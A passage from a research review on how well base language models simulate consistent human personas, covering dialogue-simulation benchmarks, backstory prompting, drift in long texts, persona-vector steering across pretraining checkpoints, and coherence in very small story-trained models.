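| LMSYS | 3.63 → 3.46 | 3.50 → 3.39 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.95 → 0.95 |
| MultiWOZ | 5.27 → 5.12 | 5.28 → 5.04 | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.65 → 0.71 |
| DialOp | 12.9 → 12.3 | 12.9 → 11.9 | 0.53 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.64 |

The larger model predicted human replies better in all ten comparisons, with perplexity 3% to 12% lower. This is the most consistent benefit of size in the base model tests described so far. The gain was modest, and the larger model was not quite twice the size of the smaller one in one family and about twice the size in the other. The gain may not come from modelling the speaker better, since better spelling, grammar or general knowledge would also lower perplexity.

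MAUVE hardly changed with model size on the first three collections, where scores were already near the maximum. It rose more on the last two, in which the simulated user has a fixed list of goals. Goals give a speaker something to stay consistent with, so the larger rise might be an early sign that larger base models keep to a character's intentions better. But DialOp supplied only 306 turns to predict, from 117 conversations, and the paper reports no margins of error for these scores.

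Base models also spread out their requests more like people do than post-trained models did. In the trip-planning task, human users expressed an average of 0.9 assigned preferences per turn, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and post-trained models 2.8 to 6.6. In one case, the other speaker opened with a greeting, and the person and the base model both replied with a pleasantry, while the post-trained model immediately asked for outdoor seating.

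### Why a convincing next turn is not a steady character

All of these tests place a single generated reply after a real conversation, so they can't show what happens when a model has to continue from its own earlier replies.

The earlier example of bold and cautious authors, who answer in character 90% of the time, shows why this matters. Suppose one model uses the whole text and another uses only the previous answer. The table gives the chance that a later answer matches the first one.

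| Answers since the first | Model that uses the whole text | Model that uses only the previous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

The second model drifts until its answers have almost nothing to do with where it started. Both models give bold answers half the time overall, so comparing all their answers with those of the population would not show a difference between the two models. Testing the first reply after one real answer would not show it either.

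An ideal simulator would not drift in this way. After one bold answer, the probability that the author is the bold type is 0.90. There is an 82% chance that the next answer is bold, which would raise that probability to 0.99, and an 18% chance that it is cautious, which would lower it to 0.50. The weighted average of the two outcomes is still 0.90. As the text gets longer, the probability moves towards 0 or 1, so the character becomes more definite. A base model whose characters fade must therefore be losing earlier evidence or using it badly.

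The measures in the table below differ in whether they would notice a change of speaker.

| Measure | What it examines | Would it detect a change of speaker? |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on human replies | One real reply after a real conversation | Indirectly, since a model that ignored the speaker's earlier turns would predict worse |
| MAUVE | All of a model's replies together | No |
| Variety among the eight replies | Alternative replies to one conversation | No, and switching speakers would raise the score |
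| Sequences of requests, greetings and so on | Up to three turns, only one of them generated | Barely |
| Correlations between answers | Several answers from one simulated person | Yes, if the answers reflect lasting traits |

Base models' replies vary more than those of post-trained models, which helps in simulating a population but can be a weakness in simulating one person. On Reddit, the eight replies from a base model amounted to 6.2 to 6.5 different ones, compared with 3.3 to 5.1 for post-trained models. Each conversation has only one real reply, so there is no human baseline for how much one speaker's replies would vary.

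### How context ties a model to one speaker

Kang and colleagues use the term "binding" for the narrowing of the mixture to one speaker. A sample of the speaker's writing can cause binding. In one Reddit thread, a video-game player complains in lower case, without apostrophes, that other players hate the character he uses. The base version of Mistral Small 24B continued in the same style: "maybe im just disappointed that im not better".

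Demographic labels constrain a model much less. Suppose a prompt states someone's sex, age group, education, income, region and political party, and these labels divide the roughly 260 million adults in the United States into 2,400 equal groups. Each group still contains more than 100,000 people. Singling out one person would take about 17 more yes/no facts, each independent of the others and splitting the remaining people in half. A life story can supply that much detail without listing it, since word choice and tone also carry information.

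A longer description can partly make up for a weaker model. The blurred model from the earlier example needs six bold answers in a row to assign the author's type the same probability that the sharp model assigns after one. However high that probability gets, the blurred model answers in character at most 60% of the time. More context helps a model identify the character only if the model has learned how such a character differs from others.

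### Life stories as prompts

The idea of binding base models with long life stories comes from Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*. They had language models answer the request "Tell me about yourself" about 10,000 times. Each answer, or backstory, became the opening of a new prompt. The researchers then:

1. asked each simulated person demographic questions several times, to estimate the probability of each age group, income and so on
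2. matched backstories to real survey respondents by multiplying the probabilities of the respondent's traits
3. added the respondent's demographic details to the matched backstory
4. asked the survey questions one after another, keeping the earlier answers in the prompt.

They tested two base models, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, on six to eight questions from each of three surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. The main measure was the Wasserstein distance, which is how far answers would have to move along the response scale to turn the simulated distribution into the human one. The table gives results for the version of the method that assigns each respondent the best-fitting backstory, even if another respondent already has it.

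| | Food and medicine | Politics | AI and human enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, short biography | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B, backstory | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, short biography | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, backstory | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Two random halves of the human sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

With backstories, Llama's answers were 3% to 11% closer to the human answers than with a short biography listing the person's traits. Mixtral's answers were further away on two of the three surveys, although the paper describes its method as better throughout. The gains of 18% and 27% in the abstract match a different comparison, between well-matched and randomly matched backstories. All the simulations were still several times further from the human sample than two halves of that sample were from each other.

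The Wasserstein distance only measures how the population answers as a whole. Shuffling the answers to each question among the simulated people would leave the distance unchanged but reduce Cronbach's alpha to about zero. Alpha was 0.63 to 0.74 with backstories and 0.59 to 0.73 with short biographies, not far below the 0.64 to 0.83 for real respondents.

These alphas are much higher than those on the personality questionnaires, where no Llama 2 base model exceeded 0.07. The most likely reason is that Moon and colleagues kept the earlier answers in the prompt, so the model could keep each simulated person's new answers consistent with them. Alpha would also rise if the model tended to repeat the letter of its previous answer. The correlations between particular questions are a stricter check. On the food and medicine survey, the correlations for Llama with backstories differed from the human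 ones by about 0.14 per pair of questions, compared with 0.06 between the two halves of the human sample. The simulated people were therefore fairly consistent, but their answers to different questions were not always related in the way real people's are.

Moon and colleagues chose very large models, so their results don't show whether a smaller base model would make less use of a backstory.

### Predicting particular people

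*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions about individuals on a much larger scale. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains about 25.9 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. A model reads the transcript of one person's session and predicts each response from the instructions and everything that person did earlier.

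Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison, across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families and at every size tested. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. The post-trained models' most likely answer was also right less often, so overconfidence alone doesn't explain their worse predictions.

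The base version of Qwen2.5 72B matched human behaviour most closely. It is larger than any base model in the more recent Qwen generations, so this result is consistent with larger models doing better. But newer generations of Qwen base models also improved, so training methods and data matter too.

Binz and colleagues then put a short interview before each transcript, giving details such as the participant's age, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. This barely affected the predictions. The change ranged from 0.02 standard deviations worse, for the post-trained Llama 3.2 3B, to 0.02 better, for Llama 3.1 70B. The effect was similarly small for base and post-trained models, and in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

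The finding gives strong reason not to expect a few labels, such as age or education, to produce a particular individual. It is weaker evidence against personas in general, because the transcript already contained the person's own choices, which may reveal more than those labels do. Binz and colleagues did not test life stories. Their models also always continued from the participant's real responses, so the study, like the dialogue tests, does not measure drift.

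### Contradictions in long texts

The most direct evidence that base models drift comes from an attempt to write longer backstories. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) had three base models (Mistral Small 24B, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B) answer a series of open-ended interview questions, with all the earlier answers in the prompt. The life stories averaged 2,500 tokens, and some reached 5,000.

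The researchers report that base models in particular often stray over texts of this length. A speaker might say that she grew up in California and later claim to have always lived in another state. Some answers turned into website code or a credit for sound effects. In others, the model began asking the questions as if it were the interviewer. The researchers therefore had a post-trained model check every answer and reject those with factual contradictions or obviously misplaced text. The base model then tried again.

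The filtering seems to have helped, since both the length and the consistency of the backstories affected how well the simulated people reproduced the way Democrats and Republicans see each other. A contradiction early in a text may therefore make the character less coherent in the rest of it, because the model treats the contradiction as further evidence about the speaker. The failures also show that 70 billion parameters are not enough to prevent drift. A simple way to measure whether larger base models drift less would be to record how often the checker rejects answers from each model in a suite of different sizes.

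In the 2026 dialogue study, Kang and colleagues again warn that base models can drift off topic and lose track of a speaker's intentions over long contexts. They suggest that one cause is the training data, which contains few long conversations because most of its dialogue is short or consists of messages written at different times. They also say that base models have difficulty hiding knowledge a character shouldn't have, such as the right way to solve a problem that the character would get wrong. A search for contradictions would miss this failure.

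Their remedy is a "tandem" of two models, in which the base model writes several replies and a post-trained model picks one without rewriting it. On MultiWOZ, this raised Mistral Small 24B's MAUVE score from 0.67 to 0.87, which suggests that the base model could write suitable replies but did not do so reliably. But the score fell from 0.71 to 0.40 when Qwen3 14B wrote the replies.

Naous and colleagues offer a more direct test of whether a simulated user stays in role. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A model that supplies an answer has slipped into the assistant's role. In a second test, the assistant suggests a different topic, and the simulated user should stick to the original request. Models that the researchers fine-tuned on real users' messages did better on these tests than assistant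 models told to play a user. Each test covers only one turn, but researchers could easily give both to base models of different sizes.

Post-trained models drift too, often toward or away from their default persona. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) tested seven models and found that assigned characters faded over long dialogues as the models returned to their default behaviour. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), three models drifted away from their usual assistant persona in conversations of up to 15 turns about therapy or philosophy, but hardly at all in conversations about coding. A base model has no comparable default, so we can't use these results to predict how its characters would change.

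Characters can also become clearer as a text goes on, as they would with the ideal simulator. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated long public meetings and measured how easily a classifier could identify the speaker of each turn. Models fine-tuned on such meetings changed less between early and late turns than models that were only prompted, and the fine-tuned models' later turns were often easier to attribute than their early ones.

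Short tests can miss many of the contradictions in a long story. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,000 story prompts and an automatic checker for contradictions in facts, character traits and the rules of the story's world. The checker quotes the conflicting passages. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) followed simulated stories for 20 steps. Stopping after 10 would have missed 37% of the contradictions in stories by a group of Qwen models, and 56% in those by a group of leading models. Neither study was designed to test base models. If larger base models also make a larger share of their mistakes late in a text than smaller ones do, a short test would exaggerate their advantage.

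## When do character traits take shape inside a base model?

The tests described so far judged base models by what they wrote. Researchers can also look for traits in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They do this with persona vectors, directions in the activations that correspond to traits such as malice or humour.

In a base model with 7 billion parameters, usable directions for some traits appear within the first quarter of a percent of pretraining. This result tracks training progress at only one model size. Apparently only one study has compared trait directions across base models of different sizes. It found almost no human-like arrangement of the directions at any size, although larger models gave more human-like answers. A direction that can push a model towards a trait is also weak evidence that the model shows the trait consistently without being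 pushed.

### How persona vectors work

As a language model processes text, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers for every token, known as the residual stream. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the list has about 4,000 entries, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors as a way to find the direction in this space that separates text with a trait from text without it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The steps are:

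1. Write two opposed descriptions, one of a character with the trait and one of a character with the opposite trait, and have the model generate text from each.
2. Have a second model, the judge, score every text for the trait and for coherence, and discard the texts that fail.
3. Average the residual stream at one layer over the generated tokens, separately for the two sets of texts.
4. Subtract one average from the other.

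The persona vector is therefore

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

where h̄⁺ is the average for texts that show the trait and h̄⁻ is the average for texts that show the opposite. Suppose the residual stream had only three entries, and the averages were (5, 2, 7) for malicious texts and (1, 2, 4) for kind ones. The vector would be (4, 0, 3). The second entry, which might reflect grammar or topic, is the same for both sets and drops out.

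Steering adds the vector to the residual stream while the model writes:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, μ is the average length of the residual stream at that layer, and c is the strength of the push. With c = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation, which is a strong push. If the added vector is at right angles to such an activation, it turns the activation by about 27 degrees. A negative c suppresses the trait.

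### Adapting the method to base models

Chen and colleagues set the trait with a system prompt, an instruction about how to behave, which a base model has not learned to follow. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues replaced it with a third-person description. The description says either that a man called Alex wants to cause harm and enjoys the pain he inflicts, or that he has a strong ethical compass. The prompt then starts a sentence, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside", and the model continues it. This format suits a text predictor much better than the questionnaire prompts did.

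They also added the factor μ to the steering formula because activations change greatly in length early in training. A push of fixed length could overwhelm the model at one checkpoint and have almost no effect at another.

The team studied four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. For each, they combined five pairs of descriptions with 20 situations and generated texts of up to 64 tokens. They kept only the texts that scored above 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. To test a vector, they had the steered model continue 20 other situations, ten times each, with no description of Alex's character. The steering effect is the resulting rise in the trait score given by the judge, GPT-4.1-mini. Two human raters agreed with the judge in 91% of comparisons, but this was an easy test because each comparison paired a high-scoring text with a low-scoring one.

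### Seventeen checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the method to 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion training tokens. The earliest checkpoints yielded no vectors because their text was incoherent or did not express the trait. Usable vectors first appeared at the third checkpoint, at 13 billion tokens, or about 0.22% of pretraining.

The examples from 21 billion tokens show the effect clearly. Given the opening "If Alex found a security vulnerability in a major system", the unsteered model continued with advice about protecting yourself. Steered with the evil vector, it wrote that Alex could take control of the system, raise an army and seize the world's economy.

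Two controls suggest that the vectors capture something specific to the traits. One used a random direction, and the other rebuilt each vector after randomly swapping the labels on the texts. Both had effects close to zero, while the real vectors' effects were three to ten times as large.

The traits appeared at different times during pretraining. The effect of the evil vector had levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while humour was still barely steerable at the end. The researchers suggest that malice is common online and easy to imitate, whereas humour takes more skill with language.

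The result for humour isn't entirely comparable with those for the other traits, because the team steered humour at a later layer and less strongly (c = 0.3 rather than 0.5). *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that trait expression rises and then falls as steering gets stronger, and that the best strength depends on the kind of trait. A different setting might therefore have made humour look stronger.

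The early date for evil should also be treated with caution. The checkpoint closest to 12 billion tokens is the one at 13 billion, where the method first worked. The evil vector was thus already near full strength when the researchers could first measure it, and nobody knows how quickly it got there. The first usable checkpoint is an upper bound on when a trait's representation emerges, not a lower bound as the paper states, because the representation existed by then and could have formed at any earlier point. A network might distinguish malicious text from kind text well before it can write either.

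The study's pass rate, the share of texts that express a trait when the prompt describes a character who has it, comes closer to measuring prompted coherence. It generally rose during pretraining, so longer training made the model better at portraying Alex as the prompt described. But vectors from checkpoints with low pass rates could steer as strongly as those from later checkpoints. One reason is that the filter keeps only the texts that express the trait. A model that portrays an evil Alex in one attempt out of ten can still yield a good vector, but the nine failures matter just as much for judging whether it can portray a character consistently.

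### Do early and late vectors represent the same trait?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared the vectors from different checkpoints by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The earliest usable vectors had a similarity of about 0.3 to the final ones. The similarity kept rising as training continued, fastest early on.

In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions would usually have a similarity between −0.03 and 0.03. Activations do not fill the space evenly, so the true chance level is probably higher, but a similarity of 0.3 is still likely to reflect a real relationship. Most of an early vector is nevertheless not aligned with the final one, so it is surprising that early vectors steered the finished base model and even its post-trained versions.

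A partial match may be enough. A push with strength 0.5 and similarity 0.3 to the final direction has a component of strength 0.15 along that direction, and moderate pushes often work well.

Another possibility is that many different directions produce the same trait. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that vectors in different directions can have the same effects, and tests this on two post-trained models. The OLMo 3 results also support this. The team extracted evil vectors from the same checkpoint with different kinds of prompt, and each vector steered the model even though their similarities were below 0.5. A low similarity between two checkpoints may therefore be weak evidence that the trait has changed.

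Noise could also lower the similarity. Fewer texts pass the filter at an early checkpoint, so the averages are less precise. If only a quarter of an early vector's squared length reflects the trait and the rest is noise, a true similarity of 0.6 would appear as 0.6 × √0.25 = 0.3. Comparing vectors built from two halves of the texts would show how much noise there is. The choice of judge seems to matter less, since vectors built with a different judge had similarities of at least 0.93 to the originals.

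The researchers interpret the early vectors as less refined versions of the same persona, and the content of the texts partly supports this. A judge sorted the evil texts by motive, such as harm as a means to an end or cruelty for pleasure. Most motives remained about as common from checkpoint to checkpoint, but cruelty for pleasure became more common early in pretraining. In the sycophantic texts, avoiding a direct challenge to the other person's problematic views became less common. The prompts may explain the stable part of the pattern, since they were the same at every checkpoint and already described an Alex who enjoys causing pain.

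Vectors from later checkpoints generally had a stronger effect on the post-trained model. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the impolite vector's effect, and preference tuning weakened the effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors. The vectors still work after post-training, which fits the persona selection model.

### Descriptions, dialogues and stories

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested on the finished base models whether the evil vector works across different kinds of text. They extracted new vectors from short stories and from dialogues in which Alex answers a friend or colleague, starting both kinds of prompt with examples to set the trait. For OLMo, 72% of the generated pairs passed the filter with descriptions, 28% with stories and only 14% with dialogues. The model was therefore much better at portraying evil from a description than in a conversation, although the difference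 may partly reflect how well each prompt was written.

The table shows the steering effect in points on the 100-point scale. The team repeated the experiment with Apertus-8B, a multilingual model.

| Model and source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo 3 7B** | | | |
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
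| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |
| **Apertus-8B** | | | |
| Descriptions | 25.9 | 14.5 | 14.8 |
| Dialogues | 12.7 | 18.6 | 5.3 |
| Stories | 23.0 | 11.1 | 21.3 |

Every vector affected every kind of text, although the effect of OLMo's dialogue vector on stories was not statistically significant. This suggests the vectors share something that is not tied to one format. In Apertus, however, each format responded most to the vector that came from it, so part of each vector may reflect how people write dialogues or stories rather than the trait itself.

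The effects varied widely between continuations. OLMo's description vector raised the evil score by an average of 11.2 points on similar prompts, with a standard deviation of 26.5. The figures would be the same if about 15% of the continuations had gained 74 points and the rest had not changed. Scores from a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, are clearer evidence that the effect was all-or-nothing. With the dialogue vector, its scores for dialogues averaged 47.8, with a standard deviation of 48.8. Scores between 0 and 100 with this average cannot have a standard deviation much above 50, so nearly all of them must have been close to 0 (harmless) or 100 (thoroughly malicious).

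Steering may also have made the text less coherent. Coherence scores averaged 56 out of 100 with the description vector and about 71 with the other two. Any drop is hard to measure without a score for unsteered text.

### What Apertus adds

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the experiment on 15 checkpoints of Apertus-8B. The first available checkpoint was at 210 billion tokens, 1.4% of the 15-trillion-token training run, and persona vectors worked from that point on. This confirmed that the directions exist early in a second model, but the researchers couldn't observe them appearing. Apertus's first checkpoint comes after about 16 times as many tokens as OLMo's first usable one. Apertus's vectors changed less over the rest of training, as one would expect from a later start.

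Humour was easier to steer in Apertus than in OLMo, even though Apertus rarely wrote humorous text when prompted until near the end of training. This makes it less likely that base models of this size generally lack a direction for humour. The evil vector transferred less well than in OLMo, and versions from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the post-trained model. An early direction therefore does not always survive post-training in a form that steering can use.

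The evil curve for Apertus is also hard to interpret. Text from early checkpoints became incoherent at a strength of 0.5, so the researchers used 0.2 up to 4.2 trillion tokens and 0.5 afterwards. Any rise across that point could come from the higher strength. Later checkpoints were more robust to the same strength, which may matter for keeping up a character, although nobody has tested the connection.

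### Having a direction and holding a trait

A persona vector shows that a network distinguishes two kinds of text, but not which kind the model tends to write or whether it sticks to one. OLMo's unsteered continuations scored only 1 to 2 points out of 100 for evil, although the model had a working evil vector. The vector exists because the model can portray both an evil Alex and a kind one.

In the earlier example of bold and cautious authors, a persona vector would be the direction that separates the two types. Both the sharp model and the blurred one could have such a direction, and steering along it would make either model bolder. The models differ in how consistently they follow an author without steering, so steering them would not measure that difference.

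Other studies suggest that steering depends heavily on context. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that traits came through much more weakly when the model had to write an email or summarise a text. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), explicit personality descriptions in the prompt consistently overrode the vectors. In some situations, such as customer service, both the vectors and the prompts had little effect. These findings are about steering in general and do not compare base models of different sizes.

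A better test of steadiness would track a model's activations along the vector through a long text, without intervening on the model. If a malicious character stays in role, the activations should stay towards the malicious end. Researchers have tracked post-trained models this way and found that the models drift in some kinds of conversation. The same measurement on base model checkpoints would show whether longer training makes characters steadier. The OLMo experiments cannot show this because they stopped after 64 tokens.

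### The Assistant Axis in base models

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for a broader direction. They had post-trained models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the average activation when the model answers as its usual assistant, minus the average over the roles it fully played. The model's position along this axis roughly measures how much its current character resembles the assistant.

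To find out whether the axis exists before post-training, Lu and colleagues extracted it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then used it to steer the base versions. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times for each opening and steering strength. When steered towards the assistant end, both models described more supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and fewer spiritual or religious purposes. They also described themselves as more agreeable. Gemma's characters also became less outgoing and less anxious or stubborn, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

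The axis therefore has a related meaning in the base models, but they do not seem to contain the finished assistant. The researchers conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters and gains other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

In a second test, they fed the base version of Gemma the role-play texts that its post-trained version had written, and recorded the base model's activations. The three main directions along which the roles varied had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 to those in the post-trained model. The vectors for individual roles had similarities above 0.99, but this may be less impressive than it looks. The researchers define a role vector as an average, not a difference between two averages, so the vectors for quite different roles could also be very similar.

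The result shows that, when reading these texts, the base model represents differences between characters in much the same way as the post-trained model. It doesn't show whether the base model could create and maintain the characters itself, because the base model did not write the texts. In its summary of the research, Anthropic makes the broader claim that axes extracted from base models and their post-trained counterparts looked very similar. The paper describes such a comparison only for Gemma, and only with text from the post-trained model.

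Neither test shows an effect of size. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B come from different families, and the researchers deliberately chose large models.

### Trait directions in base models of different sizes

The OLMo result does not show whether a much smaller model would also have usable trait directions, because longer training cannot always make up for fewer parameters.

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) come closest to an answer in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*. They tested the base and post-trained versions of seven models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion. Their human data came from 272 Taiwanese university students who filled in seven questionnaires measuring 16 traits, including loneliness, empathy and the Big Five.

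For each trait, the researchers gave the model two versions of a completed set of questionnaires. One had the highest answers on that trait, the other had the lowest, and the remaining answers were random. The model then responded to open questions, such as how the person spends a weekend, and the difference in average activations between the two versions gave a direction for the trait. The researchers then checked whether traits that go together in people, such as positive mood and life satisfaction, also had similar directions. Across all 120 pairs of traits, they correlated the similarity between the two directions with the correlation between the same traits in people. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

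No base model scored above 0.14. Among the post-trained models, those with up to 3 billion parameters also scored near zero, but the larger ones did much better:

| Model | Match between directions and human traits, base | Match, post-trained | Strength of trait relations in answers, base | Strength, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −0.06 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.14 or less | 0.42 | – | 1.41 |
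| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.13 | 0.66 | 1.28 | 1.53 |

The last two columns come from a separate test of the models' answers. Hsu and colleagues put one student's real answers to one questionnaire in the prompt and asked the model to fill in the other questionnaires as that student. A strength of 1 means the traits were as strongly related in the model's answers as in people's answers, and a higher figure means the model exaggerated the relations.

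This second test measures prompted coherence, which seems to improve with model size. Across all 14 models, larger ones reproduced the human pattern more closely. The base versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B nearly matched the agreement between two random halves of the human sample. The Llama 2 base models did far worse on personality questionnaires at every size, perhaps because they were prompted with a short biography, which reveals much less about someone's traits than 5 to 28 of their own answers. The models in this second test are also newer. They tended to make unrelated traits slightly positively correlated, which may be a sign of remaining response bias.

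The base models gave fairly human-like answers without human-like trait directions. Among the seven base models, the two measures were barely related, with a correlation of 0.17. Perhaps base models don't represent each trait as a single direction, or perhaps the method fails to find the directions.

There are good reasons to doubt Hsu and colleagues' method. Their prompt contained 114 questionnaire answers and an instruction to respond as the person who gave them, so a base model might have continued the questionnaire instead of answering the question in character. Moskvoretskii and colleagues guarded against this by discarding texts that didn't show the trait, but Hsu and colleagues don't describe doing so. Hsu and colleagues also say they set all of a trait's items to the highest or lowest answer. Each Big Five trait had one ordinary item and one reverse-keyed item, so the Big Five profiles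 would have been contradictory unless the reverse-keyed answers were reversed.

The researchers acknowledge that the directions were also noisy, especially in small models. Even in the post-trained version of Llama 3 8B, only 9 of the 16 directions reached a reliability of 0.3 when they compared two halves of the data. The near-zero scores of the smallest models are therefore weak evidence that trait directions are absent. An unlucky choice of layer doesn't explain those scores, though, because the researchers used the best-matching layer they had sampled for each model.

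Hsu and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict a student's answers to one questionnaire from the model's activations when the prompt contained that student's answers to another. The probe reproduced the human pattern well for both base models they tested, scoring 0.82, but it did almost as well for the post-trained version of Qwen2.5 0.5B, scoring 0.73. Because the probe was trained on real students' answers, it could have learned the relations between traits from them, in which case the model's activations would only have needed to encode the answers in the prompt.

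*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison by size, but for much simpler concepts. Billa steered five Pythia base models towards particular one-word answers, such as the name of a continent. The number of concepts that responded rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 at 6.9 billion, with no gain after 2.8 billion. The average increase in the probability of the target word grew from 1.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

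This is some evidence that larger base models have more directions usable for steering, but naming a continent is very different from portraying a character. Billa also found that information a classifier can read inside a model may have no effect on the output. In Gemma 2 2B, a classifier could identify the answer with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers did not change the output.

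Extracting the Alex vectors from every size of Pythia, at several checkpoints, would separate the effect of parameter count from the effect of training tokens. The smallest models might never write coherently enough about Alex to pass the filter, and then the results wouldn't show whether they lacked the trait or only the ability to express it in writing.

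## Where does coherence break down in small models, and why?

A small base model may fail a persona test because it has no coherent persona, or for a more basic reason. At least five different failures can produce the same poor score:

| Failure | Evidence that would identify it | Where researchers have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Not understanding the answer format | The model answers a direct question badly, but gives the right continuation a higher probability than a wrong one | Base models with up to at least 12 billion parameters |
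| Not writing fluent text | The text is ungrammatical or repetitive, whoever the character is | General models with a few hundred million parameters or fewer; about 1 million if trained only on simple stories |
| Not inferring the author from context | Reading more of an author's text barely improves the model's predictions | Below about 160 million parameters on simple patterns, with gradual improvement up to at least 8 billion |
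| Losing track of who said or did what | Grammatical text mixes up names, facts or roles | Below about 410 million parameters in stories of a few sentences; up to 70 billion in long life stories |
| Having a trait but not expressing it | The model's activations, or its behaviour after tuning, reveal a trait that its answers did not | Base models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters |

No study appears to measure all five in a single suite of models of different sizes, so the sizes in the table come from different tests and are only rough. The sizes also depend heavily on training. In some tests, a well-trained model matches one with ten times as many parameters.

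### Grammar comes before consistency

In 2023, general-purpose models with about 125 million parameters could rarely write coherently for more than a few words. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether this was because the models were too small or because their training text was too varied. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand, then trained models with about 1 million to 80 million parameters on those stories. Each model completed about 50 story openings ten times each, and GPT-4 graded the completions out of 10 for grammar and for consistency with the opening.

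| Model | Parameters | Grammar | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on TinyStories, eight layers** | | | |
| Width 64 | 1 million | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Width 128 | 2.5 million | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Width 256 | 8.3 million | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Width 512 | 28 million | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| **Trained on general text** | | | |
| GPT-2 small | 125 million | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 6.4 | 6.0 |

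A model's width is the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each token. Between the two smallest models, grammar improved by 1.1 points and consistency by 2.7. Eldan and Li describe consistency as emerging at this step. But they tested no widths in between, and consistency kept rising at larger widths, so a gradual improvement fits the scores just as well.

Adding layers improved consistency more than grammar. At width 128, going from 2 layers to 12 raised the grammar score from 6.4 to 7.3 and the consistency score from 4.8 to 7.2. Eldan and Li suggest that a model needs depth to follow the context and width to store facts.

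In one story opening from TinyStories, Alice and Jack meet a girl who introduces herself as Jane and asks their names. A model with 2.5 million parameters had Alice reply that her name was Daisy. A model with 21 million parameters but only one layer had Jack introduce himself as Jane. A four-layer model with 33 million parameters got both names right. All three replies were grammatical, but the first two models lost track of the speaker's name.

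The consistency score covers names, events and setting, but it doesn't measure whether a shy character stays shy. The comparison with GPT-2 also favours the story models, because the openings resemble the text those models were trained on.

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, studied why such small models did so well. They trained models with 262,000 to 33 million parameters, each on a single dataset, such as children's stories, stories for college-educated readers or ordinary web text. The models trained on college-level stories wrote about as coherently as those trained on children's stories, and became coherent sooner. Models of the same sizes trained on web text struggled to write coherently. The best predictor of coherence was how few distinct word sequences the training text contained. Both kinds of story were repetitive because a language model had written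 them from templates.

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick also found that the small models were coherent only on the kind of text they had trained on. This limits TinyStories as evidence about personas, because a model with a few million parameters can write consistent stories in a narrow domain, but a general base model has to imitate many kinds of author.

In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.25 million to 35 million parameters on more varied stories. Replacing a general vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens with one of 4,096 tokens designed for the stories raised coherence by 26.7 points out of 100. It also cut the model from 65 million parameters to 35 million, mostly by removing parameters that only stored the larger vocabulary. An older TinyStories model nearly matched their best model on grammar but was less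 coherent, which is further evidence that grammar and coherence are separate abilities.

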